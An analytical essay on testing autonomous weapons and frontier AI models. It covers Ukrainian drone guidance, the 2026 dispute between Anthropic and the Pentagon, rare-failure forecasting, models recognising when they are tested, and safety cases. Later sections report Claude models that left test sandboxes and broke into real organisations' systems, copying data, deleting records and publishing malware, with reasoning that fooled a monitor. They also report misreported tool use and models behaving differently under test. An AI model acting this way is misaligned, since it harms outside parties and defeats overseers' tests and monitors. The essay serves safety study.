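A typical small attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot steers it into the target. Jamming often breaks the link in the last seconds, when the drone flies low and its signal is weakest. Developers on both sides found two main solutions. One is to connect the drone to its pilot with many kilometres of thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect. The other is software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way without the link.

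Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance of this kind raised the share of drones reaching their targets from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. An army needs about seven drones for each hit at a 15% success rate, but only about 1.3 at 75%. Nobody ran a controlled trial, and pilots may have used the better drones on easier targets, so the true gain could be smaller, though it would have to be much smaller to make the software useless.

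These drones would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive, because a person selects each target. Their success is good evidence that software can follow a vehicle through jamming, but much weaker evidence that it can decide which vehicle to attack when decoys, ambulances and farm lorries are nearby.

American drones often did badly in Ukraine at first. Ukrainian forces stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 after the drones crashed and missed their targets, according to The Wall Street Journal. Skydio also found that its earlier reconnaissance drone coped poorly with jamming. Its engineers visited Ukraine repeatedly and built a new model that can fly without GPS. They learned about Russian jamming there because no American test range had the same equipment operated by an actual enemy.

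### The case for learning by use

Seven months after approving the 2023 directive, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Trump administration went further in September 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) described the command as a response to a buying system too slow for the technology. By December its planners had near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

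Cheap drones come much closer than a missile shield to meeting the conditions that made telephone software reliable. Armies use them every day, and a lost drone harms nobody on their side. Crews usually notice a miss at once, and engineers can try a change on a few drones before installing it on the rest.

They can also learn quickly. Suppose an old version hits 20% of its targets and a new one hits 30%. If the two were equally good, luck would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time after 200 flights with each. At $500 a drone, the 400 flights would cost $200,000, and Ukraine was losing nearly 400 drones a day in 2023. American engineers, by contrast, had only 20 tests of the homeland missile interceptors in 24 years.

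Supporters can add that delay can also cause harm. A drone that arrives a year late cannot protect the soldiers who needed it, and they may have to use unguided artillery instead, which can be more dangerous to civilians. If the enemy adapts within six weeks, a weapon that spends two years in testing may enter service with excellent results against jamming that the enemy no longer uses. The directive itself allows some risk, as its definition of failure states that reducing unintended attacks does not mean "never engaging targets".

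### Mistakes that should not be lessons

The opposing argument is that a later update can't undo some failures. A drone that misses a tank wastes $500, but one that hits a school bus kills children. For the same reason, nobody would let a pharmaceutical company find a drug's fatal dose by selling it.

Mistaken attacks are also harder to learn from, because armies often do not find out about them. The drone destroys itself, the victims are behind enemy lines, and the crew may record a success. Suppose a force makes 10,000 autonomous attacks a month and one in 1,000, or ten a month, hits civilians by mistake. If investigators hear of one in five of these mistakes, they will receive an average of two reports a month. If a software update then doubles the error rate, the average will rise to four, but four or more reports would arrive in about 14% of months even without the update. The force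 might need several months to be sure that something had gone wrong, and in each of those months an average of ten more attacks would hit civilians.

Target selection is also vulnerable to common-cause failure, because every drone running the same software may misidentify the same kind of vehicle on the same day.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different failures. Combat is a good test of whether a drone can navigate, resist jamming and hit the target its pilot has chosen, but a poor test of how often the drone itself chooses the wrong target. An army could therefore update navigation software freely while requiring people to select targets until the recognition software has passed thousands of staged encounters. It could relax this requirement first in places without civilians or friendly forces, such as a stretch of sea that everyone else has left. The directive already partly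 reflects this approach, because it doesn't require senior review for weapons whose targets are selected by an operator.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of June 2026 also tried to combine the two policies. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but also required a way to stop an attack, records of how each weapon selects its targets, and a central register of failures and near misses. A register would make learning by use less haphazard, provided that crews know when a mistake has happened. The committee gave the Pentagon's test office the job of checking performance against adaptive enemies, although the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

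### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over who should decide whether a model is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic's model Claude was already widely used for military work such as intelligence analysis and planning. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked for the right to use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

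Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, gave its reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. ("Department of War" is the Pentagon's secondary name.) He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but wrote that the most capable AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and it had not accepted. Fortune (2026) reported the company's complaint that new contract language from the Pentagon "made virtually no progress" on either exception.

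The government held that elected leaders and the armed forces, not a supplier, decide how to use a weapon within the law. After an early court decision in the government's favour, Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quoted Todd Blanche, the attorney general, as writing that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The government also argued that a model with too many restrictions could be unreliable, because it might stop working during an operation and cause the operation to fail.

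Anthropic feared that a model would attack when it should not, while the Pentagon feared that it would refuse to act when soldiers needed it. A test programme under Directive 3000.09 would have to measure both kinds of failure. Amodei's statement gave no failure rates, and the Congressional Research Service noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Without measured failure rates, Anthropic's judgement was a reasonable basis for withholding its product, since the directive requires positive evidence that a weapon works. The government could fairly reply that its own review process exists to weigh that evidence, and that a commander needs to know before a battle which orders a system will carry out.

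On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and stopped other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws.

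The courts ruled differently on the two designations. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one in August as "unlawful retaliation". She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to treat the company's restrictions as a risk to military operations. Neither ruling decided whether current models are reliable enough to choose targets.

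Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

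## Frontier AI models: tests that the system may recognise

Companies find it hard to predict how their AI models will behave even in everyday use, let alone in an extreme use such as choosing targets. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. People use the same model to write software, draft letters and ask about their medicines, so its operational profile includes almost anything a person can type. Developers shape its behaviour by training it with examples and rewards. Nobody has written a specification of good behaviour exact enough for the kind of proof that Claude wrote for software libraries, so developers depend heavily on tests. They face the familiar problems of scale, realism and interaction, and a new one, which is that a model can sometimes tell a test from real use.

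### A hundred failures a day

Suppose that a model receives a billion requests a day and gives a dangerous answer to one in ten million. That makes

10^9 × 10^-7 = 100

dangerous answers a day. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the failure is no more common than this would take

3 ÷ 10^-7 = 30 million

trials without a failure. Safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of questions.

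A developer could generate 30 million test answers, which is only 3% of a day's use. Nobody can read that many, so developers use other models as graders. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, staff will have 3,000 false alarms to read, and the grader may still miss a dangerous answer. Even if all 30 million answers were safe, the model could still give as many as 100 dangerous answers a day in use. Lowering that upper limit to one a day would take three billion trials on an unchanged model.

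### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

Testers of a language model can measure how close it came to failing, whereas a missile test shows only whether the interceptor hit. The model picks each word partly at random, using probabilities it calculates, so the same question may get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Researchers can often use these probabilities to work out how likely a particular harmful answer is, even if the answer never appears in testing.

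Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast failures in much larger use. Their method concentrates on the few riskiest questions in a test, because these cause much of the danger. If p is the probability that a question produces the harmful answer, they give the question a score of

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. Statistical theory about extreme values allows three shapes for the tail of a distribution, and this line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

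In practice, each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the logarithm of p for the riskiest question shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability of 10^-8 and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10^-6. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast repeats that step:

| Number of questions | Exponent | Probability for the riskiest question |
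|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |

The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the riskiest of the 1,000 questions had a probability of 1 in 2.5 million instead of 1 in a million, the forecast for 100,000 questions would fall to about 1 in 12,500.

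To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write large sets of questions asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these questions to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be, then measured the actual risk. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions. In a smaller test that counted harmful content anywhere in a full answer, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

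This forecasting method succeeds where Butler and Finelli's extrapolation for flight software failed, because testers can measure tiny probabilities directly instead of waiting for failures. But the longest forecasts covered only about 1,000 times as many questions as the tests. Jones and colleagues did not check forecasts for millions or billions of questions, because generating the real answers would have cost too much. They also drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, whereas real users find new uses for a model and attackers change their questions until one works.

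The straight line can also miss a failure that has a separate cause. If one request in a million contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time, the ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary questions will probably show no sign of it, just as a program that mishandles leap days can run correctly for years.

### How well models recognise tests

Forecasts of this kind assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves.

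*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether the request seemed to serve a real need or to measure the model. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older models, so models released since then may well score higher.

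Some of this apparent skill comes from how researchers choose the records. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, every model rated conversations as more like real use when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, so a comparison that ignores who wrote them can measure writing style instead of the ability to recognise tests. Asking a model whether it is being tested also introduces the idea of a test. The scores therefore measure what a model can detect when asked, and a model that cannot detect a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

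In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, when asked, classified between 98.9% and 100% of records from six groups of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. But its unprompted written reasoning mentioned a test of its conduct in only 27% of cases in tests for scheming, and never in tests of coding and mathematics. Testers who search only the written reasoning would therefore greatly underestimate the model's ability to recognise tests.

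### Does recognition change behaviour?

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Because they deliberately trained the model to behave this way, the experiment shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. Li and colleagues cite several other experiments, including some by Anthropic, in which changing the internal signals linked to test recognition also changed safety-relevant behaviour.

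Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that recognition has already influenced the results of tests of current models' conduct. In early 2026 the outside evaluator Apollo Research examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It gave the model's awareness of the tests as a reason for being unable to assess its alignment properly, according to Ivanov, a contributor to an online forum. (Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.)

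By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that writing that it is in a test has little effect on what a model does. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can be good at one but not the other.

These findings are compatible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model in its study internally distinguished tests from real use. A model might respond to that distinction without writing about it, in which case comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't would miss the effect. Testers can't assume that recognising a test changed a result, or rule it out by reading the model's reasoning.

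A simple example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that a model recognises 90% of tests and also mistakes 5% of real requests for tests. It misbehaves in a tenth of the situations it takes for real and in none of the others. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of

0.10 × 10% = 1%

but in real use the rate would be

0.95 × 10% = 9.5%

Running a million more of the same tests would only measure the 1% more precisely. Tests can also overstate the rate of misbehaviour. If the model misbehaved only when it classified the situation as a test, testers would measure 9% and users would see 0.5%.

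### Tests built from real conversations

One response is to build tests from real use. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations and replaced the older model's last answer with one from a new model. Automated graders then counted how often the new answers contained misbehaviour. This comes close to the statistical testing that Littlewood wanted for Sizewell B, because the test questions occur in roughly the proportions in which people ask them.

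The method largely solved the recognition problem for GPT-5.2. The model classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several models. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

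Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. They did better on the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in eight. Williams and colleagues attributed the largest errors to differences between the replay equipment and the real service. They estimated that with perfect equipment no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

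OpenAI states that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing even once in a million replays. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial tests, in which people or other models search for inputs that cause failures.

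A replayed conversation also contains the original model's earlier answers. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in real conversations, but traces of the original model still affected how test-like the conversations seemed. They recommend using conversations from the same family as the model being tested, which OpenAI did. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether independent researchers, who have less choice of data, could use public conversations instead. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check on a company's figures.

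### When the simulation was real

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August. A later search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

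The models had been doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player tries to break into a made-up company's computers and find hidden information. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the exercises had noticed. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | How it described the real systems | How the run ended |
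|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It used up its computing allowance, after eight failed attempts to give up |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | It ran out of time |
| Internal research model | A copy of the internet, and later a real company | It stopped of its own accord |

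The harm was real. Opus 4.7 copied user data and deleted records, and 15 outside systems installed malicious software that Mythos 5 had published.

Anthropic first attributed the incidents to a false belief. The models had been told there was no internet, so they treated whatever they found as part of the exercise. The company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it had described, was the only one that had stopped.

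In September Anthropic revised this account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Researchers had shown each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which rated 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of cases. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the model was reckless in pursuing its task.

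The researchers also restarted the run from a point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of re-runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of re-runs, the same share as without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet made it abandon its plan every time, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

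These re-runs may exaggerate the problem, because each began in the middle of a run that had already gone wrong. They are still strong evidence against the simplest version of the July explanation. If a false belief had been the only cause, weakening the belief should have changed what the model did.

The research model's encouraging result in July did not hold up either, because it came from a single lucky trial. When the researchers restarted the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company and stopped, it stopped again in only about 5% of re-runs.

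### What the exercises had measured

Telling a model that nothing in a test is real changes the conditions of the test. The exercises measured how well Claude could attack computers when it had been told that no one could be hurt. This is a reasonable way to measure skill, but it gave little information about how Claude would treat real systems. Once the connection was open, the instruction also made the test more dangerous, because Claude could use it to explain away every sign that the systems were real.

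Models can also mistake ordinary use for a test. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned a test of its conduct in only 0.018% of real conversations, but at a billion conversations a day that would be 180,000 conversations daily. If a model is more careless when it thinks nothing is at stake, some of those mistakes could do harm. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to the problem, because many training exercises are simulations and a model that assumes it is in one is usually right.

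Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this serious. None had given the model both mixed signals about what was real and a task with no permitted solution. The tests were also imprecise. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure. The version without these exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but by no more than the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, so Anthropic released it, a decision the company now calls a mistake.

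The company has since added tests modelled on the incidents. In 150 runs of a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by breaking the rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so 31% and 33% of the time, and only in runs where they had stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave much better in a real system, or they might convince themselves that it too is simulated, as Mythos 5 did. The new tests cannot easily distinguish these possibilities, because the only fully convincing test would again put real systems at risk.

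Preventing accidental connections is necessary but not enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions.

### Long runs, tools and other models

A model that answers one question gets one chance to fail. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, gets thousands. The Mythos 5 run contained 1,881 actions. If each action had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in a run of that length would be

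1 − 0.9999^1881 ≈ 17%

The steps of a run are not independent, however, because the model reads what it has already done. Researchers inserted a reminder that Mythos 5 must not touch any system outside its task. The model stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Testers who give a model one question at a time can't observe this effect, much as AT&T could not have observed a spreading failure by testing a single switch.

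OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar experience with an agent built for long tasks. Limited use by OpenAI's own staff revealed new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had not detected. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring. It then replayed some of the situations in which the agent had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the agent noticed that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines without a good reason. OpenAI was able to learn from these failures while the agent had few users and could still be withdrawn. However, replaying known failures tests only the fixes for those failures.

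Simulated tools let researchers test agents without letting them act on real systems. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent. They had a new model continue each task while a second model simulated the tools' responses. A third model then compared the simulated version with the real one, and at first it picked the wrong one as real only 11.6% of the time. The error rate rose to 49.5%, about the level of chance, after the researchers gave the simulating model the original record, a copy of the code as it then stood, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. So a realistic test of an agent is possible, at least for coding. It is harder when the new agent does something its predecessor never tried, because the records then contain no similar response to copy.

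Developers also use models to monitor other models, but both can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it relied on the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Like the crew of the Gettysburg, the monitor needed a separate source of information. The filters on Anthropic's released models would have blocked the three incidents described in July, but Anthropic had switched them off for the exercises.

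There is much less evidence about groups of agents. Each of the four incidents involved a single copy of Claude. In one simulation, Anthropic let models find notes from other agents explaining how to attack Hugging Face. None of the eight released models it tested carried out the attack, but a variant that researchers had trained to cheat at its tasks did so in 38% of runs. The result is reassuring about only one kind of influence in one scenario. Anthropic is now adapting its tests to include several agents, impossible tasks and runs of thousands of turns.

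### Safety cases for AI models

By August 2026 OpenAI was basing some decisions on more than test scores. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the company would keep its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation. Ideally, the documents would become full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

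In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for models during research, use by staff and public release. A model needs a review before moving to the next stage. During research, models train without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that one has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

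In a safety case for a training run, a company might claim that the model cannot seriously harm anyone outside the company. It could support this with separate claims that the training computers have no route to the internet, that monitors would detect a connection, and that the stop mechanism would work in time. Engineers can test each of these claims far more easily than they can test whether a model will always behave well. They can open a connection on purpose to check that the monitors detect it, and they can trigger the stop mechanism 3,000 times to check that it works in time.

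The best argument for safety cases is that they let a developer rely on simple equipment where the model is too complicated to test, as Littlewood relied on the simple backup at Sizewell B. They also state their assumptions, so critics can challenge a particular one and staff know which conclusions to withdraw if it proves false. A developer that refused to use safety cases would have to wait for billions of trials or decide without stated reasons.

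The containment calculation has a weakness, though, because a fault in the isolation would be present in every run. Suppose that a model tries to reach outside systems in one run in 100, and that there is a 1% chance that the isolation has a fault. The chance of an incident in any one run is then about one in 10,000, but 10,000 runs would most likely produce either no incidents or about 100. Anthropic's exercises had a fault of this kind. A safety case written for them in the spring of 2026 would probably have stated that the models had no internet access, because everyone involved thought so, and stating it would have helped only if someone had then checked it.

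Evidence about the model's behaviour is weaker still. Li and colleagues point out that any safety case based on tests the model can recognise must allow for the model behaving differently in use. OpenAI's tests missed the failures of its long-running agent, and Anthropic's missed those of Mythos 5, so a safety case based on either company's results would have been wrong about the behaviour that mattered most. The company that writes the safety case also wants to release the model. Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 shows how easily a company can choose a model for its usefulness when the safety evidence is unclear.

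How far to rely on a safety case therefore depends on whether the model is being trained or released. The case can be convincing for training on isolated computers, if people keep checking the isolation. A released model has to read web pages and change its users' files to be of much use, so the case for release depends mainly on behavioural tests, monitoring and the ability to withdraw the model quickly. Independent scrutiny would help at both stages. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine its records and question its staff about the incidents. The same access before a training run or a release could help outsiders find a false assumption before it led to an incident.
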